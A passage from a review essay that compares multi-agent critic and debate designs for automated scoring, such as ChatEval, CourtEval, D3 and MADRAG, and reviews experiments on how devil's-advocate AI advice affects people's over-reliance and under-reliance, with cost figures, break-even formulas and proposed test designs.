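*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives several agents different personas and lets them discuss a text as equals. CourtEval adds a defender, which answers the critic before the assessor reconsiders its score. *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024; final version 2026) compares pairs of answers by assigning advocates to each and leaving the verdict to a jury. *MADRAG* (Keramati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores school essays with an advocate, a skeptic and a separate judge.

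| System | Who criticizes | Who hears the criticism | Who defends | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEBATE | A critic attacks the score | The assessor | The assessor | The assessor |
| ChatEval | Any agent may disagree | The other agents | Nobody in particular | All agents, by vote or average |
| CourtEval | A critic attacks the score | The defender and the assessor | The defender | The assessor |
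| D3 | Each answer's advocates attack the other answer | The judge and the jury | Each answer's own advocates | The jury, with the judge breaking ties |
| MADRAG | A skeptic lists the essay's weaknesses | The judge | An advocate lists its strengths first | The judge |

ChatEval, the oldest of the four alternatives, tested whether discussion helps when every agent has the same role. Its agents chose the better of two chatbot answers to each of 80 questions, and Chan and colleagues compared the choices with the majority view of three people. A single ChatGPT agent agreed with the majority 53.8% of the time. Two agents with identical roles, speaking twice each, also scored 53.8%, so the additional calls did not improve agreement. Two agents with different roles scored 60%.

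The 60% figure is often quoted as evidence for varied roles, but with 80 questions it amounts to 48 correct choices instead of 43. Even if the varied roles had corrected five mistakes and introduced none, a standard sign test would give a p-value of 0.06. With GPT-4, the gain over a single agent was two questions. Adding more turns produced no clear improvement. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show why any test of assigned roles should include a comparison with identical agents.

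### What a defender adds

The comparison between CourtEval and DEBATE comes closest to isolating the effect of a defender, because the systems' other roles are similar. Each CourtEval round takes three calls, and four rounds take 13 in total, compared with nine for DEBATE. Kumar and colleagues report that four rounds take about 12 times as long as a single agent and cost $0.0377 per text for each quality. Scoring 1,000 texts would therefore cost about $38 on one quality, or $151 on all four SummEval qualities.

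CourtEval reports an average Spearman correlation of 0.621 on SummEval with GPT-4o, compared with 0.592 for DEBATE. These figures can't show whether the defender helped, because CourtEval's lead, like the paper's DEBATE baseline, looks too regular to have come from fresh runs. With GPT-4o on SummEval, all eight of CourtEval's correlations are between 4.8% and 5.0% higher than DEBATE's. With Gemini on Topical-Chat, all eight are higher by exactly 0.010.

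In one of the paper's examples, the assessor gave a summary 3 for coherence, while the human score was 2. The critic proposed a 1, the defender said that was too harsh and suggested a 2, and the assessor agreed. A critic working alone might have pushed the score too low. In another example, the critic correctly proposed lowering a 3 to a 2 and the defender wanted to keep the 3. The assessor sided with the critic, so the defender only added computation and a chance of error.

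The defender is prompted to "criticize feedback as much as possible". This effectively makes it a second devil's advocate that argues against the first, and it too argues regardless of who is right. Letting the critic agree with good scores, as DEBATE does, would protect them with less compute.

### What a separate judge adds

MADRAG gives better evidence about the effect of hearing both sides. For each quality of an essay, such as its ideas or organization, the advocate describes only strengths and the skeptic then describes only weaknesses. Neither gives a score. The judge reads both descriptions, along with essays that people have already scored, and chooses a score. Keramati and colleagues also ran versions that left out the arguments, the scored essays, or both.

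The next table covers cases where at least one human rater gave the lowest or highest possible score. These cases are hard for language models, which tend to give scores near the middle of a scale. The two sets contain responses to different essay questions, and the average error is the average distance from the extreme human score.

| Version | Calls per quality | Set 7: within one point | Set 7: average error | Set 8: within one point | Set 8: average error |
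|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1 | 42.4% | 1.56 | 75.9% | 1.23 |
| With advocate and skeptic | 3 | 57.5% | 1.38 | 63.8% | 1.26 |
| With scored examples | 1 | 75.3% | 1.14 | 85.5% | 0.83 |
| With both | 3 | 79.5% | 1.00 | 88.3% | 1.01 |

Scored examples helped far more than arguments, and they needed no extra calls to the judge's model. On the 2,474 cases from Set 7, examples raised the share of scores within one point by 33 percentage points, compared with 15 for arguments. Adding arguments to the examples raised it by another four percentage points. On Set 8, which had only 67 cases, arguments without examples made the judge less accurate. All these results come from a single run.

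The examples make the prompt longer and need human scores. But a team that plans to check a critic against human scores already has scored essays and can set some aside as examples. It should try this before adding a critic. The arguments seem most useful for broad qualities such as organization. For conventions, which cover spelling and grammar, the version with examples but no arguments sometimes did better.

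Keramati and colleagues also examined 173 cases in which MADRAG's score differed from the average human score by more than a point, although the human raters roughly agreed with each other. They attributed about a third of the errors to "debate framing capture", in which the way the arguments framed the question shaped the judge's decision. In another 17.5%, the judge accepted a false claim from the debate. Arguments can therefore still mislead a separate judge, even though it has no earlier score of its own to defend.

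MADRAG's score was too low in 146 of the 173 cases. The skeptic speaks last and the advocate can't reply, which may be part of the reason, though nobody has tested the reverse order. In 46 of those 146 cases, the main cause was that the judge counted placeholders for removed names and dates as the student's errors.

These experiments remove the advocate and skeptic together, so they don't show what the advocate adds to a skeptic working alone. They also don't test an assessor that scores the essay first and then decides for itself whether to revise the score, so they don't isolate the benefit of a separate judge. The closest test of a separate judge is in DEBATE, where adding a Tie-Breaker, a fresh reader for unresolved disputes, improved the results.

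Research on question answering suggests that repeating a judgment helps more when the judge hears both sides. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), a GPT-4-Turbo judge read arguments for competing answers and decided several times, and the majority verdict counted. This raised accuracy by 4 percentage points over a single decision. When the judge heard an argument for only one answer, repeating the decision lowered accuracy by up to half a point. Repetition removes random mistakes, but the same misleading claims can affect every judgment of a one-sided argument. An assessor that reconsiders several times after reading the same bad objection could have this problem too.

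A system could instead try to discard weak objections automatically, for example when the critic's model assigned low probabilities to the words it produced. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *The Confident Liar*, tested such confidence signals on essay scoring with an advocate and a critic. The signal distinguished an argument with a serious failure from one without 80% of the time for the advocate but 63% for the critic, compared with 50% for guessing. Another language model decided which arguments had failed, so these figures depend on an imperfect judge. Confidence is too weak a signal for choosing which of a critic's objections an assessor should see.

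### Would more votes do as well?

D3 reports the largest gains of these systems. On MT-Bench, a single GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with human verdicts 72.5% of the time. Agreement rose to 85.1% with D3's one-round version, in which three advocates argue for each answer, a judge scores the combined arguments, and five jurors with different personas vote. It was 86.3% with the multi-round version, in which one advocate for each answer responds to the other side and to the judge's feedback before the jury votes.

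Much of the gain seems to come from the size of the jury. Harrasse and colleagues report the following results for the one-round version.

| Jury | Agreement with human verdicts | Consistency when the answers are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| One juror, no persona | 72.5% | 81.7% |
| One juror with a persona | 74.8% | 83.2% |
| Five jurors, no personas | 81.3% | 90.1% |
| Five jurors with personas | 85.1% | 94.8% |

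The juror in the first row is as accurate as the single judge that saw no debate. If that juror read the debate, the debate alone didn't improve accuracy. If it didn't, going from one juror to five also introduces the debate, and the two effects can't be separated from the table. A row for five jurors voting without a debate would have separated them.

D3's advantage was also much smaller with Llama-3-70B in every role. The one-round version scored 73.9%, compared with 68.3% for a single judge and 73.1% for ChatEval.

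By the published token counts, the one-round version uses 3.6 times as many tokens as a single judge, and the multi-round version uses 5.5 times as many, although the text gives this second figure as 4.65. These multiples are probably too low. A single judgment takes 850 tokens on average, so five jurors who each read the question and both answers should use about 4,250 before counting the debate, yet the published total for the one-round version is 3,050.

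The multi-round version saves money by stopping when the gap between the two answers' scores settles or when the debate reaches a preset budget. Of 1,200 debates, 58% stopped by the second round, and forcing debates to continue after they had settled changed only 6% of verdicts. A system with a critic could likewise stop once the assessor's score has stayed the same for a round, even if the critic is still objecting.

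A fair comparison gives debate and voting the same number of calls or tokens. Few studies have done this for judging, and existing judging studies disagree about whether debate is worthwhile.

*SLMJury* tested how well small models could judge whether answers were correct when given the right answer for reference. The best vote among three different models was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best model alone. With 64,824 judgments, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Debates cost more than the strongest participant working alone and were less accurate, with the best result in each of three setups falling 0.69 to 3.29 percentage points lower. However, a critic that must assess quality without a reference answer has a different task.

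Voting added so little because the models made the same mistakes. The same limit applies to averaging. If each score has an error variance of σ² and the errors of any two scores have a correlation of *r*, the average of *K* scores has an error variance of

σ² × [1 + (K − 1)r] / K.

When repeated scores have a correlation of 0.8, averaging three of them cuts the variance by 13%, and averaging nine cuts it by only 18%. Averaging repeated scores from the same assessor removes random variation but leaves most of the errors they share. A critic could in principle do better if it raises something that every repeat missed.

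Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, found little sign of that in panels of three identical models that checked whether supplied evidence supported a claim. Across six benchmarks, the panel's accuracy ranged from 4.4 points below a single judge's to 8.5 points above it, with two reliable gains and one reliable loss. The panel and the single judge ran on different variants of the model, so the comparison can't show what the debate caused. But within the panel, second-round arguments added few new ideas, and much of the change came from a shift in how readily the panel accepted claims. A team could often produce such a shift without a debate by changing the threshold for accepting a claim.

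Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) make the opposing case in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*. They argue that a majority vote can be wrong even when some judges have the right answer, and that discussion lets those judges persuade the others. They prove that, in their mathematical model, debate increases correctness compared with a fixed group of independent judges. The proof depends on correct arguments being persuasive enough, which is in doubt for a critic told to object.

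There is more equal-budget evidence for question answering. *Debate or Vote* (2025) found that majority voting accounted for most of the gain credited to debate. Across seven benchmarks, voting without any discussion raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 72.1% to 76.9%. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared a three-round debate among three agents with a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model. Across 23 small models, debate lost its advantage when voting had the same budget. Debaters changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, but nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange.

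In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate beat voting only slightly on average, because losses on some questions largely offset wins on others. The votes helped to identify cases in which a debate would be safe, but not those in which it would be useful. Calling in the critic only for difficult texts, for instance when three independent scores disagree, may therefore not select the texts where it would help.

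Longer discussions are an even less promising use of money. *L-MAD* (2026) tested one to five rounds on legal reasoning questions and found that accuracy fell as rounds were added. It suggests that this happens because agents start to criticize valid reasoning. Given the question-answering results, a critic of scores should have to beat repeated scoring at the same cost. The results don't prove that such a critic will fail, because an essay has no single correct answer for a majority to find.

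### A test with four arms

A team can make that comparison on its own texts. It needs a held-out set with human scores, which means texts that nobody used to write the prompts or choose the number of rounds. The test compares four ways of scoring them:

1. A single assessor that gives a score with reasons.
2. The same assessor run several times, with its scores averaged.
3. The assessor with a neutral second agent.
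4. The assessor with the critic.

All four should use the model that the team plans to deploy, because the choice of model can greatly affect the results. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) ranked nine language systems and found that Kendall's tau with the human ranking ran from 0.17 to 0.89 depending on which model judged. The neutral agent and the critic should have the same round limit, freedom to stop and instructions about reasoning, so that they differ only in the critic's instruction to oppose. The number of repeated scores should be set so that their total cost matches the critic's average cost. The repeats need some randomness, because a model on its most predictable setting may give almost the same score every time.

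Each text's first score can serve all four arms, as the single assessor's result, the first of the repeated scores, and the starting point for both discussions. This saves calls and prevents a lucky set of first scores from favoring one arm. With 300 texts and one round, the test takes at most 2,100 calls: 300 for the first scores and 600 more for each of the other three arms.

For each arm, the team should report the rank correlation, RMSE and mean score, with the human mean alongside. Spearman's rho is a better choice than Kendall's tau here because averaged scores have fewer ties than whole-number ones. Recalculating RMSE after subtracting each arm's average error, estimated on separate texts, also helps show whether the critic does anything that adding a constant would not. When the task is to choose between two answers, the team should instead report agreement with human choices, and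 should also include the repeat-run control for instability.

The differences between arms also need confidence intervals, which a paired bootstrap provides. A program draws 300 texts at random from the original 300, allowing repeats, and keeps all four arms' scores for each text together. It then calculates the difference between the critic and each other arm, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results for each difference is its interval. If several texts belong together, such as 16 summaries of one article, the program should draw whole groups.

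A comparison on 300 texts can detect only fairly large effects. If each arm's rank correlation is around 0.55 and the two arms' sampling errors have a correlation of 0.8, the interval for the difference between the arms is about ±0.05, which is narrow enough to detect a gain as large as DEBATE's 0.090 over a neutral agent. Narrowing the interval to ±0.03 would take about 840 texts.

Before seeing the results, the team should choose the measure that matters for its purpose and the smallest gain that would justify the critic's cost. It should keep the critic only if it beats each of the other three arms by at least that much and all three intervals exclude zero. Otherwise, the team should use the cheapest arm that no other arm beats by the same standard. An uncertain result counts against the critic because the critic costs more and can make scores worse.

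These invented results for 300 essays show how the rule works. The human mean is 3.50.

| Arm | Rank correlation | RMSE | Mean score | RMSE without the average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single assessor | 0.52 | 0.80 | 3.80 | 0.74 |
| Three scores averaged | 0.55 | 0.76 | 3.80 | 0.70 |
| Neutral second agent | 0.53 | 0.77 | 3.70 | 0.74 |
| Critic | 0.56 | 0.70 | 3.50 | 0.70 |

The team should drop the critic. Although it looks best on all three main measures and its mean matches the human mean exactly, subtracting 0.30 from the averaged scores gives the same RMSE, and the critic's lead of 0.01 in rank correlation is well within an interval of ±0.05. The team should pay for three averaged scores only if their gain over the single assessor passes the test after the same correction to the mean.

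## Using a critic to advise one person

People who receive an answer from an AI often stop asking whether they know enough to decide. A critic is meant to make them ask again. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured the problem in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions so that the advising model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong.

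In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the AI declined 6%. In a replication with pre-recorded wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. Across the groups with no money at stake, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%, so some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Access to the AI also raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 in the one experiment that asked about it.

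Financial incentives helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. When participants could choose whether to ask the AI, those with money at stake asked it less often and got more answers right. Even with money at stake, people with AI declined only 2% to 8% of the questions, while people without it declined 21% to 41%. Showing the advice automatically instead of on request made no obvious difference.

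These figures show how people respond to bad advice that sounds good. The researchers picked questions that the model would get wrong, so the figures don't show how often AI misleads people. If the advice were usually right, fewer admissions of ignorance could be an improvement. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether the effect is as large in that case.

Experts also defer, even on questions with no single right answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyze a data set with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report on the experiment, describes the task as deciding whether to expand or end a fictional advice program for farms. For each of four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, a coin flip decided which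 of two defensible options the agent would favor. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts did not know it had been picked by chance. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where 50% would have meant that it had no influence. This result counts against the usual assumption, noted in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

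When the analysts justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant (17 percentage points, p = 0.069). The researchers had deliberately strengthened the agent's leanings to measure their effect, so people may defer to an agent less in ordinary use.

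Both options were defensible, so analysts who followed the agent were not over-relying on it in the usual sense. But some analysts had stated a preference before the agent argued for an option. According to Mediafax, 60% of their choices changed when the agent argued for the other option, and 6% changed when it agreed. When the agent argued against a stated choice, it acted as a devil's advocate, and it usually persuaded analysts to switch to an option no better than their own. The analysts took its arguments as sincere. A critic can tell people that it will object to any choice, which might make it less persuasive. If the warning doesn't have that effect, people may just defer to the critic's objection instead of to a recommendation.

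### Challenging the person's own choice

The critic in the news-sorting experiment of Ma and colleagues always objected to the person's choice, and the researchers compared it with two other kinds of help. For each of the 20 items, the 140 participants chose a category, received help from an AI and then made a final choice. The AI had one of three roles:

- The recommender named the category it considered most likely and highlighted the words for and against it.
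- The analyzer highlighted the words for and against every category and pointed out two likely ones, but recommended neither.
- The devil's advocate highlighted only words against the person's choice and marked another category.

Each participant worked with an AI that was right on either 90% or 65% of the items, and the researchers told them which they had. In a pilot, people working alone were right about 80% of the time, so one AI was more accurate than they were and the other was less accurate. The three roles and two levels of accuracy made six groups, averaging 23 people each.

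When the AI's own prediction matched the person's choice, the critic presumably marked the AI's second-choice category. The table shows what this means for someone who would otherwise have kept their first answer.

| Person's first choice | AI's prediction | Category the critic marks | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | A wrong one | Harm |
| Right | Wrong | The AI's wrong prediction | Harm |
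| Wrong | Right | The right one | Help |
| Wrong | The same wrong category | The AI's second choice, which may be right | Help, if it is right |
| Wrong | The other wrong category | The AI's wrong prediction | None, unless the person picks the third category |

If participants got about 16 of the 20 items right at first, about 16 of the critic's 20 objections were to correct answers. The display gave participants no direct way to distinguish these objections from the useful ones. A recommender with 90% accuracy shows people when its answer matches theirs, which is good evidence that they are right, but the critic's output left this out even though the critic had the same information.

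The next table gives the main differences between the roles, with the p-values that Ma and colleagues state.

| Measure | AI right on 90% of items | AI right on 65% of items |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Recommender higher than analyzer (p < .001) and critic (p < .05) | Analyzer higher than critic (p < .001) |
| Over-reliance | Critic lower than analyzer (p < .01) | Analyzer (p < .001) and critic (p < .05) lower than recommender |
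| Under-reliance | Recommender lower than analyzer (p < .01) and critic (p < .001) | Critic higher |

The critic did not give the best accuracy with either AI. Ma and colleagues conclude that it consistently reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance, but the evidence that it reduced over-reliance is uneven. For someone considering replacing ordinary recommendations with a critic, the relevant comparison is with the recommender. Over-reliance was significantly lower with the critic than with the recommender when the 65% AI was used, but with the 90% AI the critic differed significantly only from the analyzer.

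Over-reliance on the 90% AI was also measured on only two items per person, or about 46 decisions in a group of 23. A measured rate of 50% would therefore have a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points, even if every decision were independent. The result for the 65% AI is more precise because that AI was wrong on seven items, giving about 160 decisions per group. Ma and colleagues name the small sample as the main limitation.

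When the 65% AI was wrong, people ended up right more often with the analyzer or the critic than with the recommender, whether or not their first choice had been right. This makes sense, since neither role explicitly recommended a wrong category. The groups were too small for significance tests at this level of detail.

The critic in this experiment could only highlight words. It used LIME, a method that estimates how much each word pushes a model towards or away from an answer. A language model could explain in sentences why a story about a film studio's merger belongs under business. This would make its good objections more useful, but also its bad ones more dangerous. The experiment is therefore better evidence about having an AI always oppose the person and never give its own judgment than about how well current models argue.

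### When less over-reliance means more mistakes

A critic can make people follow bad advice much less often and still leave them with more wrong decisions. Suppose an AI advises a person on 100 yes-or-no questions and is right on 80. The person follows the advice 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. They are then right in 72 of the 80 cases with good advice and two of the 20 cases with bad advice, a total of 74.

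If a critic is added, the person follows bad advice 60% of the time instead of 90%, so over-reliance falls by a third. But they now follow good advice only 75% of the time. They are right in 60 of the cases with good advice and eight of the cases with bad advice, for a total of 68, which is six fewer than without the critic.

The critic led to 18 additional rejections, 12 of good advice and six of bad advice. Two out of three were mistakes because good advice is four times as common as bad advice here.

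For a general rule, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *O* the fall in over-reliance and *U* the rise in under-reliance. The critic prevents (1 − *a*) × *O* errors per case and causes *a* × *U*. The two are equal when

break-even accuracy = O / (O + U).

In the example, over-reliance fell by 0.30 and under-reliance rose by 0.15, so the break-even accuracy is 0.30 / 0.45, or two-thirds. The critic helps if the AI's accuracy is below that and does harm if it is above. If the AI is right 60% of the time, correct decisions would rise from 58 to 61 in 100. The formula also works for questions with more than two options if the two rates count wrong final decisions, as Ma and colleagues' rates do.

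Equivalently, over-reliance must fall by more than *a* / (1 − *a*) points for every point that under-reliance rises.

| AI accuracy | Fall in over-reliance needed for each point of added under-reliance |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 points |
| 65% | 1.9 points |
| 80% | 4 points |
| 90% | 9 points |
| 95% | 19 points |

As AI systems become more accurate, critics of this kind become harder to justify. An AI that is right 95% of the time leaves few errors to catch, so even a small rise in under-reliance outweighs a large fall in over-reliance. This calculation assumes that people react to the critic in the same way however accurate the AI is, but people who know that an AI is usually right may dismiss more of the critic's objections, both good and bad.

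### General doubt and better discrimination

A critic can lower over-reliance by making people suspicious of all advice or by helping them tell good advice from bad. Over-reliance alone doesn't show which happened, so it helps to compare how often people follow right advice with how often they follow wrong advice. The gap between the two rates widens if people got better at judging advice. If they only became more suspicious, both rates fall and the gap stays the same.

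These invented cases all use an AI that is right on 80 questions out of 100.

| Situation | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 90% | 90% | 74 |
| Critic that causes general doubt | 70% | 70% | 62 |
| Critic in the example above | 75% | 60% | 68 |
| More discriminating critic | 85% | 60% | 76 |
| Person always follows the AI | 100% | 100% | 80 |

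If a critic causes only general doubt, the two rates fall by the same amount and the break-even accuracy is 50%. On yes-or-no questions, such a critic does harm whenever the AI is right more than half the time. The critic in the example improved discrimination, widening the gap from zero to 15 points, but it also created too much doubt. The more discriminating critic lowers over-reliance by the same amount but improves the results, because the person follows more of the good advice.

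In the last row, a person who always followed this AI's advice would do better than all the others, including the one with the better critic. A person can improve on this only if more than half of the advice they reject is wrong. That standard is demanding, and people often miss it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone.

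Someone might accept fewer correct decisions if following bad advice did more harm than rejecting good advice. In the example, the critic prevents six errors of the first kind and causes 12 of the second, so it is worth using only if the first kind is more than twice as harmful. Ma and colleagues suggest a devil's advocate for high-risk decisions where reducing over-reliance is crucial, even when the AI is accurate. But high stakes alone don't justify one. A patient with the wrong diagnosis is no better off if the doctor reached it by rejecting good advice rather than by following bad advice. The case for a critic depends on the two mistakes having different consequences, for instance when following the AI means taking an irreversible step and rejecting it means waiting for another test.

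### Opposing the AI's recommendation

A critic can instead attack the AI's advice and leave the person to judge between the two. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) tested this with hotel reviews. Half of the reviews came from guests on TripAdvisor, and the rest were fakes by paid writers who had seen only each hotel's name and website. People find the real and fake reviews hard to tell apart, and in an earlier study they were right at most 62% of the time.

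A total of 178 participants, about 45 in each of four groups, judged the same 20 reviews with help from the same AI predictions. The groups differed in what else they saw:

- One group saw only the AI's prediction.
- Another also saw highlighted words that supported the prediction.
- The dissent group saw the prediction and its supporting words, followed by a second model's opposite prediction and the words that supported that.
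- The last group saw words on both sides of the question, but all from the one model.

Over-reliance was significantly lower in the dissent group than in either the group that saw only supporting words (p < 0.001) or the group that saw both sides from a single model (p = 0.009). The second result is more interesting because it helps answer the old question of whether opposition has an effect beyond that of extra material. The dissent and single-model groups both had evidence for and against the prediction, but people took the contrary evidence more seriously when it came from another model that had reached the opposite conclusion.

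Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Reingold and colleagues present this as a success, since dissent reduced over-reliance without reducing accuracy. But the AI was wrong on eight reviews and right on 12, so if accuracy stayed the same, dissent must have caused one new mistake on the 12 for every mistake it prevented on the eight. Under-reliance would then have risen two-thirds as much as over-reliance fell. About half of the additional rejections would have been right, compared with 40% if people had rejected advice at random. At best, dissent would have made people slightly better at telling good advice from bad.

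The AI was also right on only 60% of the reviews in the experiment, compared with 87% of reviews in general. If people reacted in the same way to a critic that objected to all of the AI's advice, a 10-point fall in over-reliance would come with a 6.7-point rise in under-reliance. With an AI that was right 87% of the time, those changes would lead people to make 4.5 more wrong decisions in every 100.

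The dissenting model's main advantage over a critic told to disagree is that it did not object to everything. The two models were trained on the same reviews and gave opposite predictions on only 32 test reviews, about 10% of the total. The researchers drew the reviews for the experiment from those 32. The main model was wrong on at least eight of them, or a quarter, compared with 13% of reviews overall. Genuine disagreement between the models is therefore a sign that the advice is more likely to be wrong. A forced objection is not, because the critic objects whether the advice is good or bad.

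In normal use, such a system would leave about nine in ten recommendations unopposed. The experiment can't show how well that would work, because its participants saw a dissent on every review. People might pay more attention to dissent if it were rare, or they might become less careful when they saw none.

Mishra and colleagues review earlier work in which a second opinion that disagreed with an AI made people rely on the AI less, whether or not the AI was correct. They also describe an exception: contradictions within a single explanation reduced reliance specifically on wrong answers. This may be because a contradiction gives the reader something to check, which a bare difference of opinion does not.

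In their own experiment, 240 people judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that combined photographs with written specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs and from the specifications separately. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether the two assessments agreed or conflicted, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. Seeing the assessments agree still made people follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong, while seeing them conflict did not change people's decisions.

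This complicates the case for letting a critic agree. When a critic discusses a score with another model, letting it agree protects good scores from bad objections. But a person who sees that a critic found no fault may take that as a second endorsement and follow wrong advice more readily. In the experiment, people saw two parts of one AI and no critic, so this is only a plausible risk. A designer could reduce it by showing the critic's objections and hiding its approvals, much as Mishra and colleagues propose revealing the separate assessments only when they conflict. They also suggest explaining to people the conflict and what it means for the advice's reliability.

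### Asking questions instead of objecting

A system can also prompt people to find the weaknesses themselves. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this on writing tasks, such as analyzing a long set of product reviews, in which an AI produced a plan of its steps and a draft. Before looking over the draft, one group answered short questions that had them identify the assumptions behind the plan. A second group answered questions about what would happen to the result if a key step changed. A third group answered both sets, and a control group answered none.

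Among the 214 participants, the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Adding the "what if" questions did not improve the results and may have worsened them. Yet participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so a team that chose between the two designs by asking users would probably have picked the less effective one.

A likely explanation is that a question about assumptions directs attention to what the AI has done. If the plan assumes that all the product reviews come from verified buyers, a reader can check the reviews. A "what if" question asks the reader to imagine a different plan, which may be stimulating without exposing any error in this one. This suggests that a critic should name an assumption and say where to check it, as in "The plan treats the March reviews as typical, but that was the month of the recall."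 Ghosh and colleagues did not compare their questions with a critic's objections, so this suggestion still needs testing.

Questions also have an advantage over forced objections because they do not assert that the advice is wrong. A person who checks an assumption and finds it sound has a reason to accept the draft, whereas a critic told to object has to find another objection.

### How people take being opposed

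People did not enjoy working with the devil's advocate in the news-sorting experiment and were reluctant to use it again with either AI. They found it more mentally demanding and more complex than the analyzer when the AI was more accurate, and felt less engaged by it when the AI was less accurate. Ma and colleagues suggest that people prefer affirmation to being questioned. People may also have disliked it because most of its objections were wrong, and someone who is right 80% of the time has good reason to find constant opposition tiresome.

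Participants in the hotel review experiment reported the least trust in the AI when they saw a dissenting model. This lower trust may have been appropriate, because the AI was wrong on 40% of the reviews. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and others on different designs that make people stop and think. People often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. Users who have a choice may turn the critic off, and then it can't help them, even if it improved decisions in an experiment with paid participants.

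Conflicting advice may also shake people's confidence. Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld ran an experiment with 440 people, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. Each participant had a short conversation with another player and decided how much money to give them. Participants then predicted how much the other player had given in return, rated their confidence and saw an estimate that supposedly came from an AI. The estimate actually came from a script that set it above or below the participant's own prediction (Salvador, 2026, *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*).

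Participants' confidence fell after the advice, and it fell more among those who rejected it. Someone can therefore keep their answer but become less sure of it, which a count of changed decisions would not show. But every group in the experiment received advice, so some of the fall could have come from being asked to think about the same prediction twice.

This seems to contradict what Marcoccia and colleagues found, where access to AI more than doubled confidence when no money was at stake. The tasks explain much of the difference. The film questions were about obscure facts, and many people had no answer until the AI supplied one. In the money experiment, everyone had already committed to a prediction about a person they had just spoken to, and the AI then contradicted it. One study also compared separate groups, while the other compared the same people before and after. A critic that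 attacks a person's choice is also contradicting something they have already committed to, so it is more likely to lower their confidence than raise it.

Making people less confident is useful if they mainly lose confidence in their wrong answers. Soleimanof and Neufeld looked at how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. According to Salvador, among those with a good match, 48% of people with low confidence moved towards the supposed AI's estimate, compared with 14% of people with high confidence. Confidence made less difference among those with a poor match. This suggests that a critic would work best for people who already have a fair idea of when they are right, because they can keep their answer when an objection is bad, and would do less for those who most need help judging their own answers.

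Mediafax reports that analysts in the coding experiment who followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as the others, and that 52% of the analysts felt the final recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's. Asking people how sure or how independent they feel is therefore a poor way to tell whether a critic has worked.

### Testing a critic with its users

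A team can test whether a critic helps by comparing three groups, who get the AI's advice alone, the advice with a critic, or the advice with a display of evidence for and against each option. The third group serves the same purpose as a neutral second agent in tests of scoring models, since it gets extra material without opposition. The display may also work better than a critic. The analyzer beat the critic on accuracy when the news-sorting AI was weak, and according to Mediafax, Herdagdelen and colleagues propose presenting the case for both options as one remedy.

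For each group, the team should record how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. It can then work out the break-even accuracy and compare it with the AI's accuracy on the real task. A critic with a break-even accuracy of 70% does not help with an AI that is right 90% of the time, even if it greatly reduces over-reliance.

An accurate AI rarely gives wrong advice, which makes it hard to measure how often people follow wrong advice. Estimating the difference between two groups to within 10 percentage points takes about 190 decisions with wrong advice in each group, if people follow the advice in roughly half of them. If the AI is right 90% of the time, each group needs about 1,900 decisions in total, or 95 people with 20 items each. That is four times the size of the groups in the news-sorting experiment, and it is still an underestimate because decisions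 by the same person tend to be similar.

Including more cases with wrong advice makes the test cheaper, and the team can correct for the higher error rate by putting the AI's real accuracy into the formula. But participants may notice that the AI is often wrong and become more suspicious than ordinary users would be. To reduce this problem, the team can start with cases in the normal proportions and add the extra wrong advice later.

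For judgment calls without a right answer, a team can instead use the coin-flip design of Herdagdelen and colleagues. The team randomly assigns the agent an option to favor and measures how often people choose it, with and without a critic that argues for the other option. If the critic lowers the rate from 86% to near 50%, the agent's leaning no longer decides the outcome. If the rate falls well below 50%, people are deferring to the critic. A rate of 50% can also come from a mix of people who always side with the agent and people who always side with the critic, so the team should ask people for their preference before the agent or critic speaks and check how many keep it.

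## Using a critic in group decisions

In a group decision, a critic can challenge either the AI's recommendation or the majority opinion. Groups may need a critic more than individuals do. In earlier work that Chiang and colleagues cite, groups followed an AI's wrong recommendations more often than people working alone did. Their 2024 experiment tested whether a critic could correct this.

### Predicting reoffending with a flawed AI

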